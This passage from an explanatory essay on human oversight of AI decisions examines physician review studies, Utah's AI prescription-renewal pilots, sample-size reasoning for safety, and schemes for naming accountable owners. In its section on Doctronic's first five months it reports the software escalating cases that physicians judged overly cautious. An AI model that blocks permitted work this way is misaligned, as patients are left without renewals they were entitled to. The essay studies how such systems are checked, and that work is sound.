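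Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined a different kind of explanation, links to medical sources, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their non-randomised study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

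The sources made physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought a source supported the AI gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support. If a reviewer reads only the sources that the system picked, that shouldn't count as access to evidence outside the system's output, because the system chose what the reviewer saw.

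### When review helps, and compared with what

Doctors in that study did much better with AI than without it. But an organisation deciding whether to keep human review needs to compare the AI plus a reviewer with the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues published the counts needed to do this.

The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of about 34%. Their final answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, mostly because they stuck to their own wrong answer. They made 128 errors in total, but would have made 92 if they had copied the AI every time.

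The study shows that the same physicians can gain a lot from an AI system and still add errors to its answers. It doesn't show that dermatologists should defer to the software, because the questions came from public test sets that the model may have seen during training. On questions drawn from newer case reports, a version of the system built on a model from the same family answered only 62% correctly, although those questions were probably also harder because they had no multiple-choice options.

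Randomised evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The trial did not show that physicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

Wrong AI predictions rarely made pathologists less accurate in a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which they assessed lung samples with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and did worse as a result. Gains in accuracy were more common than losses. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they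 might have been wrong in some of those cases without the AI too. Even so, they deferred to the AI far less than reviewers did in the mammography study.

The pathologists could check the prediction against the tissue, while Cigna's doctors reportedly had no patient records to check. To put its reviewers in the pathologists' position, an organisation should give them the original evidence and time to use it, and then test whether they catch errors. It can also ask reviewers to record their own answers before they see the software's, which at least shows how often the software changes their minds.

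### Does a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that laws require of them, and that these laws can therefore do harm. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for bad decisions onto that person.

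Green would require an agency, before it adopts a system, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The Cigna case supports him, although it concerns a company rather than a government. A doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgement, and patients had little reason to suspect otherwise. Without the signatures, regulators might have asked much sooner who had approved the list.

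The pathology trial could be taken to show that oversight can work. That is compatible with Green's proposal, under which an agency could present similar results as its evidence. The trial does count against the broader claim that people can't oversee AI systems effectively. Whether they can depends heavily on the task and on what the reviewer can see.

Reviewers can reveal faults in the software as well as correct individual cases. If officers at the council keep overriding low scores for applicants who write poor English, the council can learn from the pattern that the scoring is faulty. Even officers who miss most errors might notice this one. But the council benefits only if someone collects the overrides and has the power to change the software, and a law that only requires an officer to look at each case doesn't ensure either.

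Some people also want a human to consider their case, even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. That is a reasonable thing to want from a public body, and error counts don't measure it. But a review that lasts 1.2 seconds doesn't provide it, because that is too little time to consider a case.

Green's objection is hardest to answer when the rule itself is unfair. Suppose the council set its software to favour applicants who had never claimed a grant before, and this excluded families with long-term illnesses. Officers could catch every planted error and still refuse those families, because the software would be applying the rule correctly. Testing the officers wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone has to be answerable for the rule as well.

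## Removing case-by-case sign-off in stages

If a prescription service finds that its physicians add more errors than they remove, it has a reason to stop asking them to approve every renewal. That finding doesn't show that the software is safe, so before renewals go out without review, the service also needs evidence about the software itself and a way to bring the physicians back if something goes wrong.

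### When a decision can go out unsigned

The worst error the software could plausibly make matters more than its average accuracy, because software that is right 99% of the time may do serious harm in the other 1%. The wrong acne cream may leave someone with sore skin for a week, but someone who keeps taking a blood thinner despite signs of internal bleeding could die.

A later check can achieve more when the decision is easier to reverse. If a council wrongly refuses a hardship grant on Monday and finds out on Thursday, it can still pay, so checking afterwards works almost as well as checking before. A physician who spots a dangerous prescription renewal after the patient has fallen can only protect the next patient. Utah's regulators are less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo, according to the Utah Office of Artificial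 Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

How much discretion the software has matters because people who approve a rule can vouch only for cases they could foresee. Approving a rule that releases potassium results within fixed limits is close to approving each result. But if the software has to judge whether a patient's dizziness is a side effect, nobody can work out beforehand what it will do in every case, so the approver has to rely on tests. More varied cases require more tests.

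An organisation can correct a rule only if it finds out about the rule's errors. It often hears about wrong refusals, since a patient without pills is likely to complain. Wrong approvals are harder to notice, because the patient got what they asked for and may feel well until the medicine causes harm, such as a fall. When physicians stop reading each request, the organisation needs another way to find these errors, such as follow-up calls or blood tests.

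Letting affected people contest a result is one way to find errors, and it often brings in facts the organisation lacked. It is also fair, since they bear the consequences of mistakes. But few patients contest a renewal they requested, so this protects them much better from wrong refusals than from wrong approvals.

An organisation shouldn't add these criteria up into a score, because an easy appeal doesn't help a patient who has already died from the error. If the worst error is grave and likely to go unnoticed, a person should approve each case. If tests show that the person catches few errors, the organisation should narrow what the software may decide. Errors in renewing lisinopril are hard to notice, so a careful service would ask for a recent blood-pressure reading before the renewal and another a few weeks later.

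### What Doctronic's software may renew

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists 192 drugs, including lisinopril and vitamin E. The software may renew an existing prescription for these drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement excludes controlled substances and requires patients to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The state has since removed from the list butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

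Before deciding, the software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician. It must also escalate conflicting information and signs that a medicine may be causing problems. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and each renewal is labeled for pharmacists as coming from AI. But if the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label on the bottle, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support.

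The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) said the list of drugs excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results for four drugs on the list: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The original exclusions were therefore weaker than the memo suggests. The memo also proposed screening questions about bleeding, regular physician visits, and a ban on automatic renewal of short steroid courses.

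Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood pressure or kidney function. The memo acknowledges that this missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot treats. The office still chose not to require access to health records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It proposed that Doctronic recommend that patients either share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declines both.

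The office also argued that existing renewals are often no better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many medicines without asking the prescriber, and some clinicians approve requests from a queue after a limited look at the patient's records. The comparison is fair, but the memo points out that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person.

### From every case to a sample

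Under the original agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. Doctronic now advances one group of medicines at a time, after 250 reviewed prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have averaged 1.3 patients per drug. If the new groups match the nine classes in Doctronic's drug list, the company will need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to move them all past this step.

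Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, runs a narrower renewal pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* limits it to stable patients on existing medicines, such as common treatments for depression and anxiety. Benzodiazepines and antipsychotics are excluded, according to a separate summary by the office. The software must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

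That summary also gives pass marks for Legion. The company's software and the reviewing physicians must agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement uses the same measure as a benchmark but sets no figure.

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI renews existing prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness assigns diagnosis codes and drafts exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health, an acne service, goes further than the renewal pilots because its software can also start a treatment (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

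| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Every prescription in the first phase, by two physicians | Every prescription in the second phase | At least 10% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

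A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that rules a patient out of automatic prescribing. Nolla's software may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults with mild to moderate acne. Starting an acne cream may well be safer than renewing a blood thinner by the criteria of severity and reversibility, even though a first prescription sounds riskier than a renewal.

Doctronic was still in its first phase in the latest reports, including AP's in July. The state's FAQ, which covers the October pilots, doesn't mention a move to the second phase or an extension of the agreement, whose initial 12 months ended in October 2026. The state's descriptions of Legion's phases don't indicate which one Legion has reached. The three new pilots begin with clinicians reviewing the software's work before it takes effect.

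Utah is therefore expanding the programme before the public has seen results from unsupervised renewals. Holland & Knight report that two large health systems have signed agreements for future pilots, and Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. In its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

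### Doctronic's first five months

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

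Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. The article also warns that the sample was small.

For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 720 renewals and escalated the other 280. The first physician questioned about 65 of the recommended renewals. The second sided with the software on about 43 of those, and neither physician approved the remaining 22. Physicians considered about 87 of the escalations unnecessary.

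The 97% figure makes the software look better than it should because only the disagreements got a second review. Suppose two physicians each agree with the software 91% of the time and disagree with it independently of each other. At least one will agree in 1 − 0.09², or about 99%, of cases, but both will agree in only 83%. The actual 97% is lower than 99%, which suggests that some cases worried both physicians.

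Doctronic would fall short of Nolla's 95% pass mark if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would meet it if either physician's approval were enough. It would miss Legion's 98% threshold either way.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences between physicians, but the agreement rates don't show who was right. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Doing so could lead the software to approve some of the 193 cases per 1,000 that physicians thought it had been right to escalate, as well as the 87 it had been too cautious about. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it.

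About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the software found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

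### Objections from the medical board and Michelle Mello

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without reassessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also objected that the 11 members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting. The board later ratified the letter unanimously, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

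The state's reply was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it did not answer much of the board's objection. If every renewal needs clinical judgement, as the board claims, the difficulty begins when physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The state promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before that stage. Physicians would then review renewals soon after they were issued, and later a random sample of them, while the software would still escalate difficult cases. These checks can catch errors, but no physician would assess a routine renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

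Delay can also harm patients. The May memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if he is right, it isn't known how many of those patients would use a chatbot, or how many could safely have their prescriptions renewed without an examination.

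Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, criticised the pilot in JAMA Health Forum. As TechTarget reports, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a supplier gets a system accepted and then changes it significantly without facing the same scrutiny. The state's slides list her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

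The agreement partly addresses scope creep, since Doctronic may not offer services outside its proposal and needs written approval to amend it. But Doctronic also promises in the proposal to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update the AI's safety settings regularly. The agreement does not require Doctronic to repeat the first phase after such a change, so Mello's warning still applies.

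### Liability and insurance

Doctronic must protect the two state agencies from claims arising from the pilot, and patients keep their right to sue the company.

Doctronic's terms of service made that right look much less useful. According to the May memo, one clause said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might not have enforced either clause, but a patient who read them could reasonably have given up on a claim. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. Mello had good reason to call the position unclear.

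The state's FAQ now says that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves. Doctronic's original agreement contains no insurance clause, although the company has reportedly bought a policy. Self-insurance protects patients less, because a start-up may be unable to pay a large claim.

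The FAQ also says that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". That seems to conflict with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a service has issued 250 renewals and none has caused serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the renewals are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 250 renewals, that is about 1.2%.

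| Cases with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Doctronic's first two phases, as originally planned, cover 1,250 patients. Even if none of them were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 400. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if no serious harm occurs, and about 4,700 if one does. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would still seriously harm 100 people annually.

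These limits assume that the service learns of every harm. Doctronic must report the adverse outcomes it knows about, but a patient who faints on the stairs may not connect the fall with a prescription renewed a week earlier. If the company learns of only one harm in five, 250 cases with no reported harm rule out only harm rates above 6%.

The limits also assume independent cases, but the new rule for Doctronic counts prescriptions instead of patients. Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, they would cover the circumstances of only 100 people, and the limit per patient would be 3%.

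A clean record in the first phase is partly due to physicians, who block bad renewals before patients take the pills. To learn how it would perform without them, the service should count all the dangerous renewals the software recommended, including those that physicians stopped.

Agreement rates are uncertain too. If software and physicians agree in 245 of 250 cases, or 98%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 95% to 99%. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing Legion's first test by luck. Passing by luck is much harder over the next 1,000 cases, but by then Legion's renewals reach patients before a physician has seen them.

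### Why agreement is not safety

A physician who agrees with the software may be making the same mistake. In Doctronic's first phase, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI hadn't asked for a blood-pressure reading, a physician could read the chat carefully and still approve the lisinopril renewal, and the approval would count as agreement. Physicians who see the software's recommendation first may also follow it out of automation bias.

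An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally. A service that disagreed with physicians in 3% of cases, always about whether to give a 30-day or 90-day supply, would be much safer than one that disagreed in only 0.5% of cases, but each time because it had missed a bleeding patient. Nolla's rule handles this better than a percentage alone because a single missed hard stop blocks its progress, even if agreement is above 95%.

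To measure safety, the service has to find out what happened to patients, which doesn't depend on whether a physician agrees with the chatbot. It could call a random sample of patients two weeks after their renewals, ask about falls and bleeding, and check hospital records if they consent. It should compare the results with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs, because some people on lisinopril fall regardless of who renews it.

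### Sampling, and bringing sign-off back

Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Suppose a service issues 1,000 renewals a month and a badly worded question causes 20 wrong ones. A random 5% sample has nearly a two in three chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has nearly a nine in ten chance. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the errors they see, the chance of finding the fault falls to about one in three with the 5% sample and just over one in two with the 10% sample. A 5% sample will miss a single wrong renewal for a patient with an unusual history 19 times out of 20.

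The service should therefore review extra cases where an error would do the most harm, such as renewals of blood thinners and renewals for patients who take many medicines. It still needs the random sample, because it can't estimate the overall error rate from the extra cases.

Before physicians stop approving renewals, the service should specify in writing which events will require them to resume. Utah has set such conditions for Nolla and Expect Fitness. After a severe adverse event or critical system failure, they must tell the state within 24 hours, pause their automatic decisions and return to human review of every case. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but doesn't automatically require these steps. Doctronic should have to follow the same rule as Nolla, because its drug list includes blood thinners, while Nolla's software prescribes only for acne.

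Sign-off should also return if disagreements increase, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose physicians check 50 renewals a month and normally agree with 99% of them. Three or more disagreements would occur by chance in about one month in 70, so three is a sensible trigger. But if agreement fell to 95%, this trigger would go off in only 46% of months, and the service might take two months or more to notice. Checking more renewals each month would shorten the delay.

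When the service adopts a new model, rewords a question or loosens an escalation setting, the affected renewals should return to full review until it has tested the change. This would address Mello's worry about scope creep with little extra review, because a change to the questions about asthma inhalers needn't affect lisinopril. Hospital laboratories already have a procedure for switching off autoverification, and a prescription service could similarly suspend automatic renewal for one group of drugs at a time.

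All of this depends on having physicians to review renewals. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 renewals a month takes 83 hours, and a company that has moved to sampling may no longer employ enough physicians. If it can't quickly find more, it should pause the affected renewals, since rushed approvals would give patients little protection. It should also warn those patients before their pills run out, so they have time to see a doctor or ask a pharmacist for an emergency supply.

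## Naming the person who answers and recording the assignment

A prescription service can decide in advance to bring its physicians back after three disagreements in a month, but somebody still has to count the disagreements and suspend the renewals. Some philosophers doubt that a service could fairly hold anyone responsible for the results, because nobody fully controls what a learning system does.

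### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, its owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
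3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour as it works, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular case. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make mistakes in order to improve.
4. The operator often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. So neither of them has enough control to be responsible, and nor does anyone else.

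One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer chose a sound algorithm, and nobody programmed the lift to leave him there. Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

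The third premise doesn't fit every current system. Many suppliers finish training a model before they release it, so it no longer learns while people use it. Nobody can predict all of such a model's answers either, but test results remain informative until the supplier changes it.

### Replies to the argument

The people who chose to deploy a machine may be to blame even if they couldn't predict its specific mistake. Doctronic can know that a chat without a blood-pressure reading will miss some patients whose pressure is too low, even though it can't know which patient on lisinopril will faint. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he treats this as a separate issue. In another note he says that statistics on lift performance don't help settle responsibility, since they guarantee nothing about a particular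 lift. But a careful buyer would want those statistics before installing a lift.

This reply covers only careless choices. A company that tested its system properly, warned its users and had good reason to expect more benefit than harm wasn't wrong to deploy it, but someone may still get hurt.

People can also accept responsibility in advance by taking on a role. A ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while they were asleep, because their job includes choosing and instructing the crew on watch. Rule-level sign-off works the same way, because the physician needs to control the protocol but not each case.

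People sometimes take responsibility after the fact for harm that wasn't their fault. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologises and pays, even if nobody could have foreseen it. But a company could abuse this practice by paying an employee to take the blame for a system that other people control.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer or operator must pay for harm even if they took every reasonable care, so nobody has to prove fault. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but his premise about control is a weak objection to strict liability, which doesn't require control. He also notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

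The remaining gap is harm for which nobody deserves blame because everyone took proper care. Matthias accepts this result for a remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, and it's hard to see why it should be less acceptable for a learning machine. Someone who doesn't deserve blame can still have a duty to explain the harm and prevent it from happening again.

### Blaming the nearest person

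When an automated system fails, people often blame an operator who had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, but they had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators. They had to infer it from a tank, and they reached the wrong conclusion. The plant's managers had known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

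In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The official report listed several causes, including poor training and confusing feedback from the aircraft, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

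Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her study doesn't show how often this happens. It also concerns public blame rather than legal liability. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had already spent months on the causes by the time the story became public. That suggests a reason to assign responsibility before an accident, since people may blame someone before investigators find the cause.

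### What makes an assignment fair

Naming someone in advance could simply create a crumple zone on paper. To avoid this, an organisation should make sure that the person has five things:

- **Authority to stop the system.** Control requires a choice between alternatives, and someone who may only report a fault can't choose to stop it.
- **Access to evidence.** The operators at Three Mile Island made bad decisions partly because they had bad information. The owner of a renewal protocol needs to see complaints, reviewers' findings and what happened to patients.
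- **Time.** The Air France pilots had minutes to understand an unfamiliar emergency. A protocol's owner has longer, but only if the employer sets aside hours for the work.
- **Competence.** Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and lack of practice may have left them less able to recover from the stall. A physician who no longer treats blood pressure might similarly become worse at judging a protocol for it.
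- **Protection when they use their authority.** Boeing employees who certified their own company's aircraft reported pressure from the company. Suspending a profitable service could be just as unwelcome, so a reasonable suspension shouldn't count against the person who ordered it, even if the system turns out to be safe.

If one of these is missing, the organisation should provide it or choose someone else, often someone more senior. The person must also use their authority, much as an engineer in responsible charge must take part while the work is under way.

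### Four schemes for naming people

According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, English health organisations and their software suppliers must each nominate a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with a current professional registration. The consultancy 8fold Governance explains that the supplier's officer signs off the safety of each release.

It is less clear whether these officers answer for the result. The NHS service standard calls the officer "accountable for clinical safety", but *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide from the consultancy Safehand, says that the officer isn't personally accountable and that top management always is. Someone taking the job should get this settled in writing. Suppliers can also hire an officer from outside, a service 8fold Governance sells. An outsider may criticise the product more easily but have more trouble getting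 it withdrawn.

British banking has a clearer standard. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This largely avoids Matthias's problem, because the manager must take reasonable care over a system but doesn't have to predict everything it does.

"Reasonable steps" is still vague when applied to AI. The law firm HFW reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for guidance on when senior managers are accountable for harm from AI. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and bad practice, but no new rules. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), firms should be able to say who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying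 it. Some firms had deployed tools before making these arrangements. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when risks emerged at those firms, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

Australia names people to answer for government AI at two levels. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) has applied to most central government bodies since December 2025. Under the same agency's *Standard for accountability*, each body has accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the policy, and each AI use within the policy's scope has an owner, who answers for assessing and monitoring it. The body keeps a register with the owner's name and email address, the level of risk and, for high-risk uses, the next review date. But the minimum fields don't include who may stop the system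 or how someone can appeal. A body may also split the owner's job between business and technology staff, which could leave each group thinking the other is watching for errors.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks over several steps. It recommends giving each agent an identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. An organisation could therefore follow this advice without naming anyone. If it ties one agent to another, somebody still has to answer for the supervising agent. However, the framework also recommends giving users a human contact in case an agent malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

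Of these four, the Australian use-case owner comes closest to rule-level sign-off, because the job is tied to one system. A bank's senior manager probably has more power to stop a system, and a clinical safety officer knows more about how it could hurt a patient. A hospital could combine these strengths by naming a senior clinician for each system and giving them the power to switch it off.

### Whether anyone needs to be named

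The case for relying on the organisation alone is partly that it controls the system, has the money and usually remains after employees leave. It can accept liability for errors, as the developer of one AI test for diabetic eye disease has done, or buy insurance, as Doctronic has. A working appeals process can also correct individual decisions.

But paying for errors doesn't always give an organisation a reason to look for them. Suppose a faulty rule causes a council to refuse 100 people a £400 grant they should have received, and five of them appeal successfully. The council pays £2,000. Finding and paying the other 95 would cost another £38,000, plus staff time, so the council saves money by not looking. An insurer would have no reason to press for a search either. After the first successful appeals, an owner whose job includes looking for similar errors would have to ask who else the rule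 had refused.

The law could place that duty on the organisation instead, as the international standard for medical laboratories already does. Someone inside would still have to do the work, and regulators could more easily check whether it had been done if they knew whose job it was. The FCA's findings suggest that responsibilities can be unclear when firms don't assign them early. The findings come from observing firms rather than comparing outcomes, so they don't show that naming an owner reduces harm.

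An organization can name an owner without publishing the name. A regulator needs to know who the owner is, but an angry applicant may only need a phone number for someone with the power to fix the problem. Keeping the name off public documents could protect staff from harassment without making them less accountable.

Organisation-only accountability therefore suits wrongful refusals that people can quickly have reversed better than it suits wrongful approvals like the lisinopril renewal.

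### A register entry

The entry below is for an imaginary service that issues about 1,000 lisinopril renewals a month. The people in it are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | Renewing lisinopril at the current dose for up to 90 days, without a physician's prior approval |
| Limits | Adults with a blood-pressure reading from the last 30 days that is within the protocol's range. Dizziness, fainting, pregnancy or conflicting information sends the case to a physician |
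| System | Model version 4.2, question set 11 |
| Owner of the rule | Dr Ruth Calder, medical director, who can change the questions and limits |
| Reviewer | Dr Owen Pike, who checks a random 10% of renewals and every reported fall, with 12 hours a month for the work |
| Stop authority | Dr Calder, Dr Pike or the duty physician can suspend renewals at once. Restarting requires both Dr Calder and the duty physician |
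| Appeal route | A phone number on every renewal and refusal. A physician who can cancel or issue the prescription replies within one working day |
| Review date | 1 March 2027. Automatic renewals end that day unless Dr Calder signs again |
| Handover | Dr Ines Falk, deputy, who must sign before taking over. Until she does, physicians approve every renewal |

At five minutes each, 100 renewals take Pike a little over eight hours, which leaves him some time to investigate falls. Pike is not the owner because the owner, Calder, may be slow to find fault with her own protocol. He may be slow to point out its faults if she also decides his pay, so someone else should set it.

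### When the owner leaves

Suppose Calder resigns in January and nobody updates the register. A pharmacist reports that two patients have fainted, but the message goes to an inbox that nobody reads. Every field in the entry is still filled in, so an auditor who checked only for blanks would find nothing wrong. The handover rule doesn't help because nobody has entered Calder's departure in the service's software or told its physicians.

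The service could add updating the register to its procedure for when staff leave. Falk should then get the test results, the open complaints and the reasons for each limit before she signs, and be free to narrow the protocol or refuse it. Otherwise, she would be answering for decisions she had never examined, and could easily be blamed for Calder's mistakes.

Central records can go out of date too. Australian agencies must tell the Digital Transformation Agency when their accountable officials change, but they send it their registers of AI uses only every six months. The Digital Transformation Agency could therefore have a departed use-case owner on record for several months.

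### When the supplier updates the model

A model update is harder to notice than a resignation. Suppose the supplier replaces version 4.2 with a model that writes more politely but treats "a bit woozy" as tiredness, so it no longer escalates those cases. Calder is still in her post, but she approved version 4.2, which the service no longer uses.

Pike might take months to find the fault. If the new model wrongly renews five such prescriptions a month, his 10% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. The service could find the fault sooner by running the same 200 invented chats, all containing warning signs, through each new version before patients use it. If the old model missed four of the warnings and the new one misses 20, Calder should reject the update. To do that, she needs a contract that gives her notice of updates and lets the service stay on the old version while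 testing the new one.

Existing schemes address system changes. England's standard for organisations that deploy health software covers modified systems as well as new ones, according to the NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*. IMDA lists model updates among the changes that should trigger a review. In one of IMDA's examples, PwC Singapore makes the team that built its report-drafting agents responsible for monitoring model changes, rather than the staff who use the drafts. The FCA has found that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

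The service could also have a separate program check, before each renewal, that the model version matches the register entry and that the owner's signature is still valid. If either check failed, the case would go to a physician. These checks wouldn't catch a supplier that changed the model without changing the version number, so the contract should forbid that, and the service should rerun some of its test chats every week.

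## Applying the steps to medical triage

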